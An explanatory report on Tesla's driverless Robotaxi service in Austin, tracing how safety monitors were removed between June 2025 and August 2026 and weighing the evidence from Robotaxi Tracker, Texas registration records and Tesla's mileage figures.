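# Tesla's driverless Robotaxis in Austin and the bollard crash of August 2026

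## What is the Austin Robotaxi service, and what does "unsupervised" mean?

Robotaxi is Tesla's ride-hailing service. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using Model Y cars driven by software. For months, a Tesla employee rode along to watch the driving. In August 2026, The Verge's *Tesla Robotaxis appear to go fully unsupervised in Austin* reported that this had apparently stopped. Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website that logs the service's rides and cars, had recorded 170 Austin rides in 54 cars over two weeks. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, said every ride was unsupervised, meaning that no employee was in the car to watch the driving. That same week, a passenger's video showed one of the cars driving through a line of plastic posts, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Tesla was meanwhile preparing to put the Cybercab,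 a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, on public roads.

### A ride from booking to drop-off

Passengers book through the Robotaxi app, much as they would with Uber. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* page, a passenger signs in, enters a destination inside the service area shown in the app, checks the fare and waiting time, and confirms. The car waits seven minutes at the pickup point. The passenger matches the number plate to the one in the app, gets in, fastens a seat belt and taps "Start Ride".

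The service area has grown a good deal. At launch, about ten cars operated in South Austin for a flat fare of $4.20, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla said on 3 June 2026 it was rolling out unsupervised cars in the Austin metro area. It is less clear how much of that area the cars covered in practice, since The Next Web in August still described a geofence (the digital boundary that the cars stay inside) far smaller than that of Waymo, Tesla's main rival in the city.

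Tesla also limits the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. The *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), Tesla's manual for police, fire and ambulance crews, includes every kind of public road, at any hour, in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength wind. A police officer can shrink the service area by phoning Tesla, which will then keep its cars at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) from a closed road or an emergency for roughly an hour.

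Fortune (2025) called the car essentially the same Model Y that was already on the roads. According to the manual, crews should look for gold "Robotaxi" lettering. A computer in the car uses camera images to steer, brake and accelerate. Tesla does not use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, or a prior map, which is a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and fixed objects that a company makes in advance for the car to use.

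Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, relies on such maps. It runs the larger driverless service in Austin, where passengers book its cars through Uber. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited a Bloomberg breakdown in which Waymo had more than 300 cars in Austin and a service area of more than 390 square kilometres. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company had about 4,000 cars in total in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

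The driver's seat stays empty during a Tesla ride. The car still has a steering wheel and pedals, and a blue steering-wheel icon on the touchscreen means that the software is driving. Passengers can change the temperature or play music. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* explains that they can also tap "Pull Over", which should stop the car at the nearest safe place, or "Support", which connects them to a Tesla representative. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* noted that at launch there was also a button for stopping in the lane. Having these controls doesn't make passengers responsible for watching the road.

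At the destination, the car shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights. The passenger gets out and shuts the doors, and the car drives off empty to a charging station, a parking lot, or its next booking.

Under Tesla's rules, a Robotaxi that detects a collision should stop in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and open an audio line to Tesla. The software should not drive again until a Tesla representative has reviewed the incident. If the car has trouble with its data connection or hardware, it should try to pull over. The link to Tesla's staff is therefore part of the normal design even when the only people in the car are passengers.

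Fortune (2026) reported that Cybercabs began driving on Austin streets in early September 2026 and at first carried passengers only in limited parts of the city. The cars in the August reports were Model Ys.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (FSD) to people who buy its cars, and it runs Robotaxi on the same technology, but the two products require very different things of the person in the car. People usually describe the difference using SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and two of them cover Tesla's products.

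Level 2 is driver assistance. The system handles both steering and speed, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct the car when needed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, sums this up as "You Drive, You Monitor". According to an SAE chart reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

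At Level 4, the system does all the driving, including watching the road and getting the car to safety when something fails, and everyone inside is a passenger. It can do this only within set conditions, such as one city or fair weather. Level 3 requires a human to be ready to take over when the system prompts them, and Level 5 would work on any road in any conditions. NHTSA uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5.

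The version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) that owners use is a Level 2 system, so it needs constant human supervision despite its name. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes Tesla on this point. NHTSA says plainly that no car on sale in the US drives itself. Tesla classifies Robotaxi as Level 4.

Closely related software can sit at two levels because J3016 sets the level by the feature in use and the role its designers gave the human, not by how well the software drives. A driver who stops paying attention while cruise control is on is still the driver. Tesla made this distinction within one service. Its app listing, reproduced in Appfelstrudel's *Tesla Robotaxi*, offered "autonomous service" in Austin and "non-autonomous rides" in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an employee sat in the driver's seat and supervised FSD.

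A level indicates what a company designed its car to do. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes it as a promise to the public about what a feature can do. A Level 4 car can still drive badly, and its level does not show its crash rate.

The Level 4 label also doesn't show whether an employee is in the car. Tesla was already calling Robotaxi a Level 4 system in August 2025, when its employees still rode along. In a letter of 26 March 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Tesla wrote that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, a period that includes all the months of rides with an employee aboard. That usage is debatable. Under the same plain-language guide, anyone whom the designers expect to pay attention is still driving, and paying attention was the employee's job. Either way, "autonomous" and "Level 4" don't reliably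 show whether a ride had a monitor. "Unsupervised" is a narrower term and needs its own definition.

### Who might be watching

A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who rides in the car and can intervene. A monitor in the driver's seat can use the wheel and pedals like any driver, while one in the passenger seat can mostly just stop the car. Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, wrote in January 2026 that Tesla's monitors had access to a kill switch, and that they sat in the passenger seat in Austin and the driver's seat in San Francisco. According to the fan site TeslaMagz, the Austin monitors moved to the driver's seat for highway trips, at least for a time.

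Staff elsewhere can also be involved. In remote assistance, they advise the car or approve a manoeuvre over a data link. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, the assistant might look through the car's cameras and confirm that it may cross the centre line, but the software still has to steer, brake and look out for oncoming traffic. In teleoperation, which J3016 calls remote driving, a person elsewhere drives the car directly, so they would steer around the van. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explained that a car does not count as automated while it is being driven remotely, because a human has taken over the whole driving task.

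Tesla permits both remote assistance and remote driving. It told Markey in a letter that remote operators may advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo told Markey that it has remote assistants but no remote drivers.

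Tesla also wrote that its operators do not connect to cars at will, but work through a queue of requests from passengers or the driving software. That is weaker oversight than Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described at the launch, when he said that people would monitor the fleet remotely, as Gulf Business (2025) reported from Reuters. The difference matters if the software misjudges its own situation. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, said in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help are not a safety problem in themselves, but that a car whose software gets confused without detecting it, and so never calls for help, could be.

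Put together, these roles give four arrangements. "Nobody aboard" here means no Tesla staff; there may well be passengers.

| Arrangement | Who can step in | Where it applies | What a passenger sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the driver's seat | The monitor, with wheel and pedals | Bay Area rides; some Austin highway trips | An employee behind the wheel |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | The monitor, with a kill switch; remote staff as well | Most Austin rides in the first months | An employee next to an empty driver's seat |
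| Nobody aboard, remote staff connected | Remote staff, by advice, a new path or slow direct driving | Austin rides on which the car or a passenger asks for help | No employee |
| Nobody aboard, no remote help | Nobody; the software copes or the car stops | Possibly single rides, but not the service as Tesla describes it | No employee |

If Tesla's account is accurate, many rides may fit the last row because they finish without any remote help, but the service as a whole does not, since staff are on call throughout. How often they step in is unknown. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Tesla and Waymo, and all seven declined to answer.

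Passengers can see whether a monitor is in the car, but they have no reliable way to tell whether the car is getting remote help. Robotaxi Tracker's August count has the same limitation because it relies mainly on passengers whose apps log their rides, along with other public information. When McKanna said that all 170 rides were unsupervised, he meant that no monitor was aboard. The count cannot rule out that a remote operator advised the car or drove it slowly during some of those rides.

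Tesla's Robotaxis have reportedly had this kind of hidden help before. In January 2026, when Tesla first carried Austin passengers with no monitor in the car, The Drive (2026) reported that other cars carrying monitors were following. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) noted that some earlier rides had looked unsupervised while remote human drivers were connected. Both reports are good reasons not to treat an empty front seat as proof that nobody was watching, though neither is evidence about the August rides.

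Removing the monitor is still a real change, because a person in the car can stop it at any speed. Under the limits in Tesla's letter, a remote driver can take over only when the car has nearly stopped, so they could not prevent a collision at 30 mph. At walking pace, it is much harder to tell from outside who is in charge. The car in the August video crept forward, backed up and crept forward again before it went through the posts. There was no monitor behind the wheel, but The Next Web could not establish whether a remote operator had approved the manoeuvre.

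## How did Tesla remove the safety monitors between June 2025 and August 2026?

Tesla removed the safety monitors from its Austin cars gradually, over about fourteen months. Every public ride in 2025 had a monitor. From January 2026, a few cars ran without monitors while others kept them, and monitored rides in Austin seem to have ended around early August. Musk had promised a faster change and a far bigger fleet.

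### 2025: a monitor on every public ride

According to Fortune, Musk had insisted since January 2025 that the service would have no safety drivers. When it opened on 22 June, the driver's seat was empty, but a Tesla employee monitored every ride from the front passenger seat. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*, reported that most of the invited riders were influencers who already liked the company, and that Musk wanted to limit risk by starting with only about a dozen cars. A screen in a photograph of Tesla's control room showed 112 rides and 499 miles. One car started a left turn, swerved back and was briefly in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. It was unclear how much control the monitors had, or whether remote staff sometimes drove the cars.

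A month later the fleet still had roughly a dozen cars, which had covered 7,000 miles in total, according to Fortune (2025). That is less than 20 miles a day per car.

Musk's targets were much larger. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* cites a promise that half the US population would have access to the service by the end of 2025. On an earnings call on 22 October, transcribed in AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk said he expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, and service in eight to ten metro areas. A sentence later, he said "parts" rather than "large parts".

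Musk gave the best-known fleet target in an interview on the All-In podcast. The Driven's *Tesla to add more than 1,000 cars to its Robotaxi fleet* (2025) reported it on 4 November as 500 cars in Austin and more than 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of the year. Teslarati (2025) quoted him as saying "probably 500 or more in the greater Austin area", which was more a forecast than a commitment. Even so, meeting it would have meant adding several hundred cars in about eight weeks. Musk had also said on the October call that Tesla wanted to be "paranoid" about deployment because even one accident would make headlines worldwide, and what Tesla did next fit that caution better than the fleet forecast.

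In December 2025, Musk said the monitors would be gone in "about three weeks", according to Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk claims driverless Robotaxis coming to Austin*. Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody inside, but people who ordered a Robotaxi to check still found a monitor in the car, according to Business Insider reporting cited in Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing*. At the time, Robotaxi Tracker listed 31 cars in Austin, up from 29 in November and about a sixteenth of the target.

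Tesla met the deadline only for tests and its employees' rides, as Electrek pointed out in *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. Paying passengers still had a monitor, and the service still operated only in Austin and the Bay Area, the same two markets as in October.

### January 2026: "a few" cars without monitors

Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026, seven months after the launch. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that Musk announced them on X with a video from a former Tesla engineer. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet", and that the ratio would rise over time.

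A passenger who booked that week would therefore most likely still have ridden with a monitor. The whole fleet was small. Electrek reported that Robotaxi Tracker had found 32 different Model Ys in the Austin service, and that usually fewer than ten were running at once.

At first, cars carrying monitors followed the unsupervised ones, Electrek reported from video evidence. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Musk said the rides were paid and randomly selected, and that he thought Tesla had stopped using a chase car "maybe as of yesterday or so", according to Stock Alarm's transcript. If he was right, the escort for public rides lasted only days.

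Tesla may have run a mixed fleet out of caution, for publicity, or both. Removing a few monitors at a time limits the damage if the software does worse than expected, and Waymo also began with safety drivers and withdrew them gradually. The mixed fleet also let Tesla advertise driverless rides while most of its cars still had an employee inside. Fred Lambert, who runs Electrek and openly criticises the programme, leaned towards the publicity explanation but still called the gradual approach more responsible than Musk's promises. He sensibly proposed watching how fast the ratio of unmonitored to monitored cars changed.

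### June 2026: a bigger area and fewer cars

For the next few months, Tesla kept its unsupervised cars to a small part of South Austin, while cars with monitors served a wider zone. On 3 June 2026 Tesla announced that unsupervised cars covered the whole metro area. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026), quoting Teslarati, describes this as the fifth expansion of the geofence, after those in July, early August, late August and late October 2025. The June expansion more than doubled the zone and added the I-35 highway, Tesla's factory, the airport, and suburbs such as Pflugerville and Manor.

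Tesla expanded the Robotaxi service area and, on the same day, let cars without safety monitors operate throughout it.

The fleet did not keep up with the growing service area. Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) reported about 20 active unsupervised cars in Austin, down from a peak of 25 in late April. A week earlier, Texas had published registration figures under new rules that required Tesla to register its automated cars with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported on 28 May that Tesla had registered 42 cars and Waymo 577.

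These numbers are easy to mix up, because they cover different places and different kinds of car.

| Date | Count | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 12 | Fortune | Austin cars, all with monitors |
| December 2025 | 31 | Jalopnik, from Robotaxi Tracker | Austin cars in the service |
| January 2026 | 32 | Electrek, from Robotaxi Tracker | Different Austin cars found, most with monitors |
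| Late April 2026 | 25 | Electrek, from Robotaxi Tracker | Unsupervised cars, cumulative total |
| 13 May 2026 | 39, of which 27 in Austin | CleanTechnica, from Robotaxi Tracker | Unsupervised cars in all cities |
| 28 May 2026 | 42 | Bloomberg Law, from the state register | Tesla robotaxis registered anywhere in Texas |
| 3 June 2026 | 20 | Electrek and CleanTechnica, from Robotaxi Tracker | Unsupervised cars in Austin |
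| 3 June 2026 | "Roughly 14" | Electrek | Unsupervised cars in Austin, basis not explained |
| Mid-August 2026, before a correction | 28 | Engadget, from Robotaxi Tracker | Unsupervised cars in six cities |

The drop from 25 to 20 is weaker evidence of a shrinking fleet than it appears, because the 25 included every car the tracker had ever identified as unsupervised, while the 20 included only cars still active. A car that spends two weeks in a workshop leaves the active count but stays in the cumulative one. CleanTechnica's two readings of the site, 27 Austin cars in mid-May and 20 three weeks later, are a better comparison and do suggest a dip. But 27 is also higher than the supposed peak of 25, so differences of a few cars are unreliable. Electrek reported both 14 and 20 in the same article and did not reconcile them.

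The only official number here, 42 registered cars, covers the whole state. The total alone does not show which cars carried monitors or how many were in use on a given day. Electrek's June figures of 20 unsupervised cars in Austin, 3 in Dallas and 6 in Houston add up to 29. The other 13 registered cars could have been running with monitors, waiting as spares or missing from the tracker's data.

In August, The Next Web reported that McKanna had found that some of the site's figures were lagging, changed their sources, and then found more unsupervised cars than the site had shown. It had also reported an Austin fleet of only about 17 cars, down from about 25 in the spring. It is unclear how far back the lag went, so part of the summer's decline may not have happened.

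### Why add territory before cars?

Even if the fleet stayed the same size, Tesla was expanding its map much faster than its fleet. Quartz (2026) noted that each expansion had roughly doubled the zone. The simplest reason is cost, since moving a geofence requires no new vehicles. Tesla also doesn't need to map new areas in advance, though it still has to satisfy itself that the software can handle the new roads.

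Adding cars creates more chances for one to crash or get stuck, and two hundred cars have roughly ten times as many chances as twenty. Spreading the same twenty cars over a metro area instead of one district leaves that number roughly unchanged, if the roads are equally hard, because the cars drive about as many miles a day. Passengers wait longer when the cars are spread out, and CleanTechnica expected waits to get worse after the June expansion.

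Musk gave safety as the reason on the April 2026 earnings call, saying that the limiting factor was "really rigorous validation" and that Tesla did not want a single injury as the service grew (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A shareholder asked why Tesla didn't put thousands of cars on the road to finish validation sooner. Elluswamy answered that Tesla was enlarging its own test fleet and also collecting data from customers' cars, which had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD. Because customers supervise the software, Tesla can look for rare failures without putting more driverless cars on the streets, but the data can't fully show what happens when no human is there to correct a mistake.

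Elluswamy also listed problems that have little to do with injuries. Robotaxis could get stuck and block intersections, or drop people off in slightly the wrong place. These problems are mostly a nuisance to passengers when there are 20 cars, but they could disrupt the city's traffic if there were thousands.

Musk called version 14.3 of FSD, Tesla's driving software, "the last piece of the puzzle" for unsupervised driving. In the same call, he promised version 15, a complete overhaul, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. By June, according to Electrek, Musk was saying Tesla would wait for version 15 before expanding the fleet aggressively. The statements are compatible if version 14.3 was good enough for a few dozen cars and Tesla wanted a larger safety margin for thousands. Electrek was unimpressed because Musk had tied growth to earlier updates, which were released without the growth he had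 promised.

An Electrek reader offered another theory, that every car had its own remote monitor and Tesla could run only as many cars as it had monitors. The reader's only evidence was the small size of the fleet, which ordinary caution would also explain.

### Dallas, Houston and Florida

Tesla also announced expansions early and opened on a small scale outside Austin. In early 2026, it planned to add seven cities in the first half of the year, including Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Tesla North (2026), a site that follows the company. Dallas and Houston opened in April with small service areas, and by Electrek's count their fleet of nine cars had not grown by early June. In April, Musk still hoped to operate in "a dozen states" by the end of 2026.

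The three Florida cities followed in July, just after the deadline. EVwire, quoting Tesla's second-quarter shareholder update, listed Phoenix and Las Vegas as still in preparation. The Bay Area service kept its monitors. Six cities in two states then had unsupervised rides, and The Standard noted that service was often limited to outlying areas.

Tesla said in July that customers had travelled 2.5 million paid miles in Robotaxis since the launch, only 380,000 of them (about 15%) without a monitor. Management now expected the fleet to grow by at least 10% a week, according to S&P Global (2026). At 10%, the fleet would double in just over seven weeks.

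### Was Austin already "fully unsupervised" in June?

Some Tesla followers thought Tesla had removed all the safety monitors from its Austin Robotaxis. On 22 June 2026, the anniversary of the launch, Tesla North wrote that Tesla had removed the front-seat monitors "entirely earlier this year". Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year*, a post on a vendor's blog, made the same claim in its title.

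Basenor's evidence was Tesla's 3 June announcement, which read "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area". This describes where cars without monitors could drive, and would be true even if half the fleet still had monitors. Basenor itself cited only about 20 unsupervised cars.

The claim may have been nearly right, though. Electrek's June figures showed 34 active Tesla cars across all its markets, including the Bay Area. Of these, 29 were unsupervised cars in Texas, which leaves only five monitored cars anywhere. But those figures came from the tracker before McKanna corrected it, and they are hard to reconcile with the 42 cars on the state register.

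The August reports added news about the share of rides that still had a monitor. McKanna told The Verge that Austin had "seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now", and that number plates once marked as supervised were now offering unsupervised rides, according to The Next Web. If so, some monitored rides had continued well after the June announcement. McKanna had also now identified more unsupervised cars, 54 in Austin alone, although better data accounted for part of the increase. Engadget found the report more credible because it came from neither Musk nor Tesla, but McKanna had spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team.

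## What shows that the Austin cars ran with no monitor aboard in August 2026?

Most of the evidence is a count by one person, Ethan McKanna, who told The Verge about 170 rides in 54 cars in Austin over two weeks. McKanna had also seen roughly 30 driverless Teslas in Dallas and Houston over the previous week. Tesla does not publish figures that could confirm this, and The Next Web noted that the company usually doesn't answer reporters' questions.

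Any passenger can see whether an employee is sitting in the front of the car. It is harder to know whether the logged rides were typical and how the site decides that a ride was unsupervised.

### How Robotaxi Tracker records a ride

The April 2026 version of Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology* describes a mostly manual process. Someone must first photograph the car and enter its number plate and city. An administrator checks the plate and photo and adds the car to the database. A rider can then log a trip by picking the plate from the list of known cars, entering the distance and service area, and uploading at least one screenshot or photo. The administrators check that the distance is reasonable and that the picture supports the entry.

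The site's iPhone app can also log trips automatically, a feature Robotaxi Tracker advertises as "Auto-Sync Rides". Because the tracker draws mainly on these automatic logs, its August count is more reliable than a purely manual one would be. People who log rides by hand may record only the ones they find exciting, which in early 2026 included rides with no monitor.

The April method doesn't cover how the site labels a ride as unsupervised, and its list of what a rider submits has no entry for a monitor. McKanna said that plates once marked as supervised had switched, which suggests that the site labels number plates. If so, it may count a ride as unsupervised because of the car, without anyone confirming that the front seats were empty on that trip. The site would then miss a monitor whom Tesla put back in a car for an evening. This gap would matter much less if McKanna checked the 170 rides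 one by one.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat such a check because the administrators delete the photos and screenshots after they approve an entry, partly to protect users' privacy.

The site also estimates the number of active cars from waiting times, which it collects automatically at fixed points around the city. If the app offers a car in three minutes at two places half an hour apart, at least two cars must be available. The site compares many such points to work out roughly the smallest number of cars that could explain all the waits. This method doesn't depend on who logs rides, but it can't show whether anyone is in the cars.

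News coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is, because outlets that report similar fleet counts are often repeating one database, Robotaxi Tracker. Its *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times* page lists The New York Times, Business Insider and Electrek among the outlets that have cited the site.

### From 28 cars to 54 in a week

About a week before McKanna spoke to The Verge, the tracker showed 28 active unsupervised cars across six cities in Texas and Florida. McKanna's new figures were 54 in Austin alone and about 84 including Dallas and Houston. Taken at face value, the two totals imply that the fleet tripled in about a week.

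The dates support McKanna's explanation that the site's data had been lagging. The two weeks of rides began around 6 August, so the site still showed 28 cars about halfway through them. McKanna says Austin had already stopped its monitored rides by then. Many of the 54 cars were therefore probably running without monitors while the site was not yet counting them.

The April rules may explain the lag. Riders can't log a trip in a car until someone adds it to the database. A car that loses its monitor may keep its old label until someone reports the change. The site also classed cars that Tesla was testing without safety drivers as "test vehicles" and left them out of its main count, so a car that moved from testing to passenger service could have stayed uncounted until an administrator reclassified it.

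The fleet had also grown over the summer, and the best evidence for this comes from the state's records rather than from McKanna. Anyone can look up a company's authorisation in those records, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026). Tesla had 42 registered cars on 28 May. *Tesla adds 45 Cybercabs to its Texas robotaxi fleet* (Alvarez and Juurikas, 2026) reported that it had 269 Model Ys by 31 August. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a site that copies the state's records, listed the same number a day later.

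So Tesla registered more than six times as many cars in three months, while the tracker showed a stalled or shrinking fleet over the summer. The one-week jump from 28 cars was probably mostly due to the correction, but the rise between early June and August was probably mostly real growth. McKanna's figures don't allow an exact split.

The tracker had covered the fleet better when it was small. InsideEVs (2026) found that it showed 39 unsupervised cars in Texas, close to the 42 Tesla had registered. The 39 must have included cars no longer in use, because EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) put the active count at only 20. By the end of August, McKanna had seen roughly 84 cars in Texas, less than a third of the registered Model Ys. Volunteers can photograph nearly every car in a fleet of 40, but keeping up is much harder when the company adds dozens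 of cars a month.

### McKanna's internship

McKanna's summer internship with Tesla's Robotaxi team is a conflict of interest. A former intern may hope for a job at Tesla, feel warmly toward former colleagues, or want the project to succeed. McKanna also changed the site's data sources that summer, and the change made Tesla look better.

Still, there are good reasons to take the count seriously. The tracker had published numbers that embarrassed Tesla for months, and it was still showing 28 cars in the week before the correction. A false claim would also have been easy to disprove. McKanna said that Austin had "seemingly" stopped monitored rides, so a passenger could have contradicted him by filming an employee in the front seat. The state register, which McKanna doesn't control, also supports the claim that the fleet had grown.

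The internship could even have made the count more accurate, if McKanna learned which cars had lost their monitors. But a count that relied on that knowledge would not be an independent check on Tesla. It makes sense to treat the figures as coming from someone close to the company who has a decent record, and to look for other evidence to support them.

### Riders and number plates

Other passengers described the same change in Austin on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's summary of The Verge's reporting. Their posts offer some support that doesn't depend on how the tracker labels its cars. They are not fully independent of the tracker, though, because people who post about Robotaxi rides are also the most likely to use its app.

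Engadget included an 18 August post from an X user, Abhimanyu Yadav, with a picture of a new Robotaxi number plate in Austin and the comment that it was "the 94th unsupervised one". It isn't clear whether all 94 were Austin cars or how many were still in use, but the figure is much closer to McKanna's corrected numbers than to the 28 the site had shown a few days earlier.

The relabelled plates are more informative than the new ones, because Tesla could have added new cars without monitors while the older monitored cars kept carrying passengers whom the tracker missed. McKanna reported that some of the older cars had switched to running without monitors, as one would expect if Tesla was ending monitored rides in the city. The published reports don't give the number of cars that switched.

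### How much 170 rides can prove

If the 170 rides were a random sample of all Tesla's Austin rides, and each was independent of the others, the chance that none had a monitor would be (1 − p)^170, where p is the share of all rides that still had one. That chance is about 1 in 6,000 if p is 5%, and 1 in 20 if p is about 1.8%. Under these assumptions, the monitored share was therefore below about 1.8% at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer: when something happens zero times in n tries, the upper limit is about 3/n, and 3/170 is 1.8%.

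That limit is too low if monitors stayed with particular cars, because three rides in the same unmonitored car give evidence about only one car. Treating the 54 cars as the sample raises the limit to about 5.4%.

The number of different cars also gives a rough estimate of the fleet's size. If N cars shared the rides evenly, 170 rides would involve N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^170) different cars on average. This equals 54 when N is about 57, so riders would have missed only about three cars. A limit of 5.4% would also mean about three cars.

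However, some taxis give more rides than others, because some wait near downtown while others are in the workshop. Suppose that 40 busy cars provided nine-tenths of the rides and another 60 provided the rest. Riders would still ride in about 54 different cars on average, but the fleet would have 100. Uneven use therefore makes 57 a low estimate. But if Tesla swapped cars in and out during the fortnight, fewer than 54 might have been running on any one day.

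This conclusion depends on the logged rides being typical, and they probably weren't. People who install an app to track Robotaxis are enthusiasts. They may ride often, from the same few neighbourhoods and at similar times of day. If Tesla had kept monitors for certain trips, such as highway or late-night ones, these riders might rarely have met one. They could also have avoided monitored cars on purpose, since the Robotaxi app shows the number plate before pickup and the tracker lists known plates.

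A modest bias changes the limits a lot:

| Assumption | Upper limit on the monitored share |
|---|---|
| 170 independent, typical rides | 1.8% of rides |
| 54 independent, typical cars | 5.4% of cars |
| Monitored rides one-fifth as likely to enter the log | About 8% of rides |
| Monitored cars one-fifth as likely to enter the log | About 22% of cars |

The "one-fifth" is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the bias. If 20 people took all 170 rides and each always travelled in the same part of the city, it would be fairer to treat the sample size as 20, which gives a limit of about 14%. If monitored cars ran only where no tracker user rode, the data would set no limit.

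The fleet estimate of 57 is probably too low, because riders who start from the same places keep getting the same nearby cars.

Still, only a strong bias could hide many monitored rides. The count is good evidence that most Austin rides had no monitor, but much weaker evidence that none had one, so McKanna's hedge, "seemingly", is about right.

### Checking the count against Tesla's mileage

Tesla's mileage statements offer a rough check that doesn't use McKanna's data. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy put the unsupervised total at more than 380,000 miles. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced on 3 September that the total had passed one million. The tracker's own mileage chart can't serve as a separate check, because the site fits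 it to Tesla's published totals.

By Tesla's figures, its cars drove about 620,000 unsupervised miles in the 43 days after 22 July, or 14,400 miles a day. They had averaged about 2,100 miles a day from the first public unsupervised rides on 22 January until 22 July. Daily unsupervised mileage therefore rose about sevenfold in the same weeks that McKanna saw monitors disappear from Austin.

Dividing the daily miles by the number of cars shows which fleet counts are believable. The period's midpoint, 12 August, is close to the dates of the tracker's two counts.

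| Cars | Source of the count | Miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Tracker before the correction, six cities | 515 |
| About 84 | McKanna's figures for Austin, Dallas and Houston | 172 |
| 269 | Model Ys registered in Texas on 31 August | 54 |

The first row is practically impossible, because each car would have had to average more than 21 mph for 24 hours a day, without stopping to charge or pick up passengers. Tesla may have taken the 380,000 figure from the end of June, when the quarter closed, which would spread the same miles over 65 days. Each of the 28 cars would still have needed to drive about 340 miles a day, which is very hard to believe for city taxis. This is the clearest sign that the site was missing cars before McKanna corrected it.

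A taxi that works long hours could reasonably drive 172 miles a day. The figure may be a little high, because the July total counted paid miles. If the September total did too, the cars also drove some distance empty between passengers. Including the Florida cars would lower the average, as would including any Texas cars that McKanna hadn't seen. The number of cars in use was probably between 84 and the few hundred that Tesla had registered.

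Tesla reported the mileage itself, and James noted that the company had not broken the million miles down by city, so the figure can't show what happened in Austin alone. It also can't show that monitored rides had stopped, because unsupervised miles could rise quickly while some cars kept their monitors. James wrote that "most" operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area ran without monitors, which is a weaker claim than McKanna's.

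The mileage also shows how small the sample was. If half of those miles were in Austin and a typical trip was 5 to 10 miles, Tesla gave roughly 10,000 to 20,000 unsupervised rides there in two weeks. McKanna's 170 would then be around 1% of them. A random sample of that size would be adequate, but this one was self-selected, so it may not represent the many rides that no tracker user saw.

### The Model Y fleet after August

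The number of Model Ys Tesla had registered in Texas rose to 734 by 17 November 2026, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report on the state records by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is 2.7 times the number at the end of August, or about 9% growth a week. Including 773 Cybercabs, Tesla had 1,507 registered vehicles, while Waymo had 1,321.

In May, EVXL pointed out that Tesla would need a fiftyfold expansion to meet Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1,000 working robotaxis by the end of 2026. Tesla had registered more than 1,000 six weeks before the end of the year, but they may not all have been working. IT之家 stressed that the records don't show where a car operates, and that a registered car may not have started carrying passengers.

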